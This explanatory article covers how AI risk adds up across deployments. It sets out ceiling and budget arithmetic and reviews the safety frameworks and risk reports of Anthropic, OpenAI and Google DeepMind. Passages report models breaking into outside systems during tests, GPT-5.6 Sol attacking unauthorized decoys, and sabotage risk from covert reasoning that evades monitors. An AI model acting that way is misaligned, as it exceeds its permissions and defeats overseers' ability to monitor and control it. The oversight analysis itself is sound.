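# Organization-wide risk ceilings and per-project risk limits for AI deployment

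## How risks from many deployments add up

An organization that develops or runs many AI systems exposes other people to some risk with each of them. It can limit that risk project by project or for the organization as a whole. Banks, nuclear operators and aviation regulators faced the same choice long before AI companies did. Risk, in the usual definition, combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and there are three basic ways to limit it across many projects:

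- Organization-wide risk ceiling: a limit on the combined risk from everything an organization develops and runs.
- Per-project tolerance: a limit on one model, product or deployment, which someone sets without reference to any total.
- Allocated risk budget: one project's share of an organization-wide ceiling, which someone above the project assigns to it.

An organization needs a risk ceiling before it can allocate budgets to projects, but it can also use a ceiling without budgets by keeping a running total of risk and approving no more projects once the total reaches the ceiling. In companies, the ceiling usually starts from the risk appetite, the total amount and kind of risk that the board has agreed to take.

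Writers use "risk budget" for both tolerances and allocated shares, which causes confusion. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on undetected failures in AI systems, gives each use case a "failure budget". The method weights failures by severity, counts them per 1,000 requests and compares the result with a figure chosen for that use case alone. *The CASE Framework* (2026) defines an "error budget" for AI agents as B = (1 − SLO) × N, where SLO is the service-level objective (the share of decisions that must go right) and N is the number of decisions. At an objective of 99.9%, the budget is 1,000 failures for a million decisions and 10,000 for ten million. Both budgets are tolerances that permit more harm as use grows.

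*CENTRY* (2026), a method for tracking AI risk over time, sets maximum risks for a system's datasets, hardware and models, then adds them to get a total. With an allocated budget, the total is instead set first, and the parts have to fit within it. The meaning of "tolerance" also varies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) uses "risk tolerance" for the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, which is a wider ceiling than any single company's.

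### What a limit can refer to

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish two kinds of limit that AI companies might use. A risk threshold states a likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

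That advice makes it harder to total the risk across deployments, because capability levels, unlike probabilities of the same harm, cannot be added together. Ten models just under a capability threshold trigger no more safeguards than one does. A capability threshold therefore works as a per-project tolerance unless someone adds a further rule.

Limits normally apply to residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place. A developer may support its estimate of this risk with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer can estimate absolute risk, which is the level of risk the system poses, or marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other available systems already pose.

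Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They also point out that nobody has settled the baseline, including whether it should contain a company's own earlier systems. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises the yearly chance of some attack by 0.1 percentage points over the release before. A company that includes its own earlier models in the baseline will find an increase of only 0.1 points each time, even though the ten releases together have added a full point. If the baseline includes competitors' expected systems, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

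### The arithmetic

Expected harm is the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all harms. The expected harms of separate projects add up, whether their failures are independent, always coincide, or fall somewhere between. If 50 projects each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $10 million loss, each has an expected harm of $10,000 a year, and together they have an expected harm of $500,000 a year.

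If n projects fail independently, each with probability p in a year, the chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because the chance that none fails is (1 − p)^n. This never exceeds np, the sum of the individual chances. That limit, called the union bound, also holds for dependent failures, because the sum counts a year with two failures twice and so is never too low.

The table applies a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 a year to each project as the number of projects grows. The last column instead divides a 2% ceiling on the yearly chance of any failure equally among the projects.

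| Projects | Sum of individual chances | At least one failure, independent | At least one failure, single shared cause | Equal share of a 2% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 5% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 20% | 18.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 0.1% | 0.002% |

Under a per-project limit of 0.1% a year, growing from 50 projects to 200 raises the yearly chance of at least one failure from 4.9% to 18.1%. Every project still meets its limit, and nobody has to approve the increase. Under an organization-wide ceiling of 2%, the total stays fixed, but each project's share drops from 0.04% to 0.01%. The organization must then cut the risk of each of the first 50 projects by three quarters or reject some of the new ones. If no project can get its risk below 0.1%, the ceiling has room for only 20 projects.

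Equal shares are only one way to divide a total. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a related problem, in which a deployment leaves the market and applies to re-enter several times, taking a new certification test each time. Every test has some chance of passing a system that should fail. One schedule halves the permitted chance of this error at each attempt, so the chances never add up to more than the overall limit. With a limit of 2%, the first test gets 1%, the second 0.5% and the tenth about 0.002%, which soon makes certification very hard to obtain. The paper describes resetting the limit for every test as the usual practice, but this does not limit the total chance of error across the series.

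The paper's compromise is a schedule called α-investing, in which each successful certification restores some of the allowance. Its guarantee covers the fraction of certified deployments that are unacceptable, rather than the chance that any of them is. The paper also finds that a regulator can set the overall level and let the firm divide it without weakening the guarantee. For a simple ceiling, this follows from the union bound, since any set of shares that sums to 2% keeps the chance of a failure at or below 2%.

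### Failures that share a cause

Correlated failures are failures in several systems that occur together because they share a cause, such as one underlying model. In the extreme case, all 50 projects run on the same model and all fail if it fails. The yearly chance of at least one failure is then only 0.1%, but any failure hits all 50 projects at once. If the failures were independent, the chance of three or more in the same year would be about 0.002%.

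The two portfolios have the same expected harm, $500,000 a year, but one loses $10 million roughly every 20 years, while the other loses $500 million about once in 1,000 years. Measured by the chance of any failure, the second portfolio looks almost 50 times safer, and measured by expected harm, the two look identical. To reflect the difference in severity, a limit must take into account the size of a bad year, for example by capping the chance of losing more than $100 million. Real portfolios lie between these extremes, since even separately built models share some of their errors. Aggregate risk is the combined risk of all projects after allowing for these shared errors and for overlaps.

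Insurers have to consider how risks add up because their business depends on losses that mostly occur separately. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported a warning from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, under the headline "Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts". According to the summary by Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kalinich thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Gregory Allen's 2026 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the interview, in which Kalinich said the industry could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that resulted in "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

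Capping each insurance policy does not prevent large combined losses when many customers rely on the same AI model. Some specialist insurers cap AI cover at $25 million per customer, but if one faulty model led to full payouts on a thousand such policies, the total cost would be $25 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, the insurer Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excluded events that could hit many customers at the same time.

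Since then insurers have mostly moved to exclude AI risk. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from US general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions during the year and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. A filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG obtained that option but said it had no current plans to use it. In July, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that how widely insurers were using the exclusions might stay unknown until policies came up for renewal. By November, Lucas (2026) wrote in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had yet to check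 their cover. A month earlier, Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the head of the broker Marsh had warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an industry study, names reliance on a few model providers as a source of correlated losses. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports the study's estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies that were never designed for them. The study comes from a company that sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in the estimate.

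It is hard to tell how much of the retreat is due to correlation, because CSIS also blames rising lawsuits, the lack of loss data, and insurers' inability to see how customers use AI. Its precedent for a simultaneous loss is a failure of ordinary software, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update crashed Windows computers around the world.

### Overlap and interaction

Adding risks together works only if each harm is counted once. Suppose two models offer the same help to the same would-be attackers, and either one alone would raise the yearly chance of an attack by one percentage point. Someone who can use the first gains little from the second, so the two together raise the chance by about one point, not two. Expected harms still add, but assessing the models separately counts the same attack twice.

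This makes a ceiling hard to divide among models. If two models offer the same help and the organization assigns each one only the risk it adds, nearly all the risk is assigned to the first release and almost none to the second. Withdrawing the first model later hardly reduces the risk, because the second still offers the same help.

When systems interact, adding up their separate risks can instead understate the total. Suppose one agent reads a company's incoming email and drafts payment requests but cannot move money, while another pays any request from inside the company but never deals with outsiders. If the two are connected, a stranger's email can trigger a payment. Separate assessments might put each agent's risk near zero, and the sum would be near zero too, because neither assessment includes an event that requires both agents. The union bound doesn't correct this, since it covers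 only the events that someone has listed. The remedy is to assess the combination as its own item, but the work grows quickly, since 50 systems form 1,225 pairs and 200 form 19,900.

### Units and project splitting

A risk limit also needs to specify whether it applies per query, per model or per company, because the same number can allow very different amounts of harm in each case. If each query has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a harmful event, a model that answers a billion queries a year will cause one such event a year on average, and a company with ten such models will cause ten.

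Campos and colleagues want risk tolerances stated per unit of time. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which they mean as a limit on aggregate risk. If a company applied that limit to each of ten models separately, and the risks were independent, it would be accepting up to a 65% chance each year that at least one of the models enables such damage.

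The scope of a limit has the same effect as its unit. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total permitted risk about the same.

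Per-project tolerances usually lack such an adjustment, so a team can evade them by splitting a project. If the team splits a project with a risk allowance of 0.1% a year into two on paper, the total allowance rises to 0.2%, even though the work has not changed. An organization-wide ceiling removes this gain, provided that the organization adds up the risks from all its projects.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, tested several of these effects in a simulation. Their imaginary company accepts up to $250,000 of loss exposure in a trading day. Each of its AI purchasing agents may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it buys. A price alert makes buying attractive to all the agents at once. With only the individual limits in force, and every agent following its rules, ten agents stayed within the company's tolerance, while 50 reached 2.4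 times the tolerance on average, 200 reached 9.7 times and 1,000 reached 48 times.

The alternative was a shared account that deducted, before each purchase went through, the loss likely to remain after any recovery. Exposure then settled at about half the tolerance for every fleet size. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders got all of it past the individual limits but only $459,000 past the shared account, however small the orders. The drawback was lost business, since the account let through only 14% of the purchases that the alert prompted, and once it was empty even routine orders had to wait. When a single workflow misbehaved, nesting smaller accounts inside the main one let a neighboring workflow complete 89% of its work instead of 48%.

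These results depend on charges that the researchers built into the simulation. When the shared alert also cut the typical recovery from 75% of a purchase's value to 25%, an account that kept using the old charges exceeded the company's tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the system detected the rush almost immediately. A delay of a tenth of the rush still left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and with a delay of a fifth, detection made no difference.

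## Anthropic's company-wide risk reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to limit catastrophic risk one model at a time and now assesses it for the company as a whole. Both approaches come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first published in September 2023. Until February 2026, the policy matched each model's safeguards to its abilities. Since then, it has required Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Anthropic has not set a ceiling for the company-wide risk.

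### Safety levels for each model

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set four capability thresholds. Two concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. The other two, for AI research, were the abilities to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic and to dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that reached the lower weapons threshold needed safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which protect against misuse and against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers.

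Anthropic ran a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through the process. A model met this test if its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had increased at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements such as fine-tuning had accumulated. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decided whether to go ahead. Before acting on their decision, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who elect some of the board's members.

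If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, it had to find equally strong interim measures. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it could not protect them from theft. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable as that one until its security met the standard.

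The rules set a risk tolerance for each project. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards should keep risk at "acceptable levels" but did not define those levels as a probability or an amount of harm. The rules also did not limit the number of models or how widely customers could use them.

By early 2026 the thresholds had also become harder to apply. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate an entry-level researcher's job, but added that reaching this conclusion took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised separate reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, to avoid relying on the threshold alone.

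### What a Risk Report covers and who approves it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the February 2026 rewrite, introduced the Risk Reports. It also turned the capability thresholds into a table that lists recommendations for the whole industry beside Anthropic's own, more modest plans. Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July.

Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, each report covers every model in public use on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports, either through misalignment (roughly, behavior that goes against their developers' intentions) or by automating research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

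Anthropic must assess each of these models for each threat, though it can group similar models. It must then give an "overall risk assessment" and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy has no method for deriving the overall assessment from the separate ones.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than every model it has already publicly analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both rules depend on how the new model compares with earlier ones, not on how many models are already running. A fifth model about as capable as the fourth would not require an analysis, even if it added just as much risk.

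The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether development and deployment can continue. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards, but the board and the Trust must also approve the report if the decision to continue relies heavily on marginal risk. A high rating does not trigger this requirement, so the two executives could approve a report on their own if they found a large risk but judged the benefits to be larger without pointing to competitors.

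### The February 2026 report

Anthropic presented its first *Risk Report* (2026) as an assessment of its "activities as a whole". The report covered four threats, mostly by analyzing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

| Threat | Main models analyzed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with access to an organization's systems | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
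| Automated research that dangerously speeds up technical progress | Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| Existing types of chemical and biological weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons in the hands of better-resourced groups | Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded that the risk from each threat was low and that its work to date passed a "societal cost-benefit test". Its policy page says Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but these ratings are words rather than numbers, so nobody can add them up. If "very low" meant up to a 0.1% chance a year and "low" meant up to 1%, the three "very low" threats and one "low" threat could total 1.3%. With limits of 1% and 5%, the total could reach 8%.

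Verbal ratings can also hide how much risk has increased. In April, Anthropic published a separate analysis of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rated its overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic thought it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. With a numerical rating, readers could have seen how much closer the new model's risk was to "low".

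The threats also depend on each other. Anthropic described the harm from sabotage as an increase in the chance of other catastrophes. In its example, if sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the original risk. The expected harm from sabotage therefore grows with the other risks, and a correct total would have to account for this dependence.

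For each threat, Anthropic considered both marginal risk and absolute risk. It used "absolute" in an unusual sense, to mean the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is more than Anthropic's own contribution, but less than the real industry total if other developers are less careful.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) on August 14, with a coverage date of July 15. Its misalignment section focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

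The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that misaligned computations in these models would cause after safeguards. It distinguishes misalignment that it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each kind, it uses the same product:

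remaining expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The three results are then added together. Suppose, for illustration, that broad unknown misalignment had a 1% chance of existing, would cause $100 billion of harm, and would get past safeguards half the time. It would add $500 million to the total. Anthropic used words instead of numbers, judging this kind of misalignment "very unlikely" and considering it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would reduce the harm.

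The definition is a step toward an organization-wide ceiling, because expected harms add up across models. However, it applies to only one of the threats. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but does not know how anyone could calculate the sum.

Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning harmful actions without leaving traces in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. A mistake here would raise both the probability of hidden misalignment and the share of harm that gets past safeguards. If each doubled, the expected harm would quadruple.

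Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent break-ins during cybersecurity tests. In a later system card, the document that accompanies a new model, the company explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after those incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the main claims alone led to a rating of "very low", and Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic had separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall rating includes this risk, so it could not be lower.

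The higher rating did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. Axios reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The reports' wider scope was useful here because Anthropic publishes system cards only for models it releases.

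One gap in the scope is that Anthropic does not treat cyberattacks as a core threat in their own right. Mowshowitz finds this odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. The break-ins therefore affected the rating as evidence about how the models behave, but the report has no cyber rating for them to raise.

### The argument against a unilateral limit

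Version 3.4 has no maximum for overall risk, no rule for combining threats, and no rating at which Anthropic must stop. Version 2.2 did have rules for stopping, which committed Anthropic to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, Anthropic justified abandoning these rules by arguing that the total danger to society depends on several companies. It said that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

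Whether a pause would backfire depends on how other companies respond. Suppose four developers each pose a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 4%. If one stops and the others do not change, the total falls to 3%. The pause would make the world less safe only if the risk from the other three rose by more than a third. That might happen if they had been copying the cautious company's safety methods or following its example, but the policy includes no estimate of this.

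The argument is also stronger for some threats than for others. If one company withdraws its model, someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try another company's, so the withdrawal might prevent little. But Anthropic could end the risk of its models committing sabotage inside its offices by no longer using them there, whatever its competitors did.

Even where the argument holds, it is only a reason not to promise to stop. Anthropic could still state how much risk it is prepared to add, publish how close it is to that figure, and reserve the right to exceed it if others race ahead.

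Koessler and colleagues had warned of the opposite danger, that companies which measure themselves against their competitors' expected systems may all behave recklessly. Version 3.4 has some protection against this. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small.

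Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay development. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is probably when industry-wide risk would be highest.

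Mowshowitz objects that companies change their rules too easily. The original idea was that a company would agree in advance what to do if its models reached a certain level. Mowshowitz now expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

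The threshold for automated research has changed twice since February. It originally applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic specified that "progress" meant overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The July version requires either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of progress plausibly due in large part to AI. A steady or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Mowshowitz finds this wording harder to follow but acceptable. He is more concerned about the revised threshold for new biological weapons, which now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts.

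### Contractor conversations without filters

In August, Anthropic disclosed a lapse that gives some idea of what a company-wide review catches and how long it takes. In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with blocking classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. In those 11 months, about 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges without them. The Next Web considered this more serious than the new misalignment rating or the existence of Model 2.

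Testing each model might not have revealed the problem, because the filters could work well on every model but never be applied to one group of users. The lapse lasted through several model releases, which suggests that the failure was correlated across those models.

A company-wide review should be better able to find such a gap, but the first one did not lead Anthropic to close it. By February 2026 the filters had been off for nine months. In the summary of that month's report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against existing types of biological weapons and rated the risk "very low but not negligible", without mentioning contractors.

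Anthropic turned the filters on two months later and disclosed the lapse in August, 15 months after it began. The reporting schedule explains only the last four months of that delay. Since reports can be six months apart and can leave out the 30 days before publication, a lapse that starts just after one coverage date may go unreported for about seven months. During the first eleven months, no review had led Anthropic to turn the filters on. The new policy may at least have helped reveal the lapse, because each report must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous one.

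How much risk the lapse added depends on the chance that an unfiltered exchange helps someone build a weapon. At one in a billion, 133 million exchanges would lead to 0.13 such cases on average. At one in 10 million, they would lead to 13. The chance was probably lower for contractors than for the general public, since a company can identify its contractors more easily. To apply a numerical ceiling, Anthropic would have needed an estimate like this and counted it toward its total, whereas a rating of "very low" could stay the same with the filters on or off.

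### Outside reviews

Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and contains redactions so extensive that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not for the August report. Even so, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI models, has examined parts of both reports.

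METR's (2026) *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The rating could still be correct, but any company-wide total that included it would have had the same weakness in its supporting argument. When METR published the original and updated versions of the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

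METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different access to information for each. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

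To review the section on automated research, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". This appears to be the threshold for automated AI research, the only one in version 3.4 that deals with the pace of AI progress. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

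A model that crosses this threshold counts as highly capable, even when the estimated risk is low. Anthropic must then seek outside review of a heavily redacted report, and its conditional promises to delay can apply. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a late judgment delays these obligations.

### The November 2026 delay and pause

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several company-wide delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment,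 it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

No numerical limit triggered these measures either. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic pause whenever it considers this appropriate, which Anthropic had made explicit in the April revision. The pause on releases covers all new frontier models, so it can hold back a model that would pass its individual assessment. In this respect, it works like an organization-wide risk ceiling that has been reached.

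Unlike a ceiling, the pause does not limit the risk from models already in use. Customers can keep sending more queries to those models, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Releases can resume once the filters are better, whatever the company's total risk is by then.

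## Release rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide on releases one model at a time, much as Anthropic did before it introduced company-wide risk reports. Each has a voluntary framework that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Neither framework adds up the risks of the company's models or sets a limit on the total.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the latest, and OpenAI was still applying its thresholds in November 2026. In a separate document published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

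The framework tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
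| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and sometimes adds "deep dives" such as testing by outside experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders whom top management appoints. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff must write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways harm could occur in that deployment and assesses how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.

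The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI attaches no probability to "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, argues that without a stated level of assurance for the safeguards, the document "isn't much of a commitment".

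OpenAI's rules for internal use depend on the model's level. A High model needs security against theft during development, but it needs protection against misuse only before an outside release. If it is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before using it internally at large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and development must halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

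### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated three new models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training.

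OpenAI then adopted wider measures, partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

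On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In one assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another, it went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI nevertheless judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. In tests of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks alongside decoy systems they had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests,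 and Astra never did.

This sequence fits the framework's wording only loosely. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but no new version appears to have come out before the release. OpenAI also did not fully stop developing Astra. It continued smaller-scale work, and on August 28, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions. OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then, but the framework gives detailed examples only for the High standard, so outsiders had no Critical standard written in advance to check the decision against.

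OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model rated High in AI self-improvement. The framework requires only stronger security for that rating, but OpenAI also increased its monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the rating but doubts that the added measures would be enough "if it mattered most".

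OpenAI has since begun to write rules for training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company is working on a framework for this and treats full safety cases as a long-term aim.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

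Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four domains. Three concern misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The fourth combines misalignment with the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each domain has one or more Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

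Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels to the September 2025 version for significant but less than severe harm. So far they cover weapons and misalignment. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for models that reach the misuse thresholds, to protect them against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

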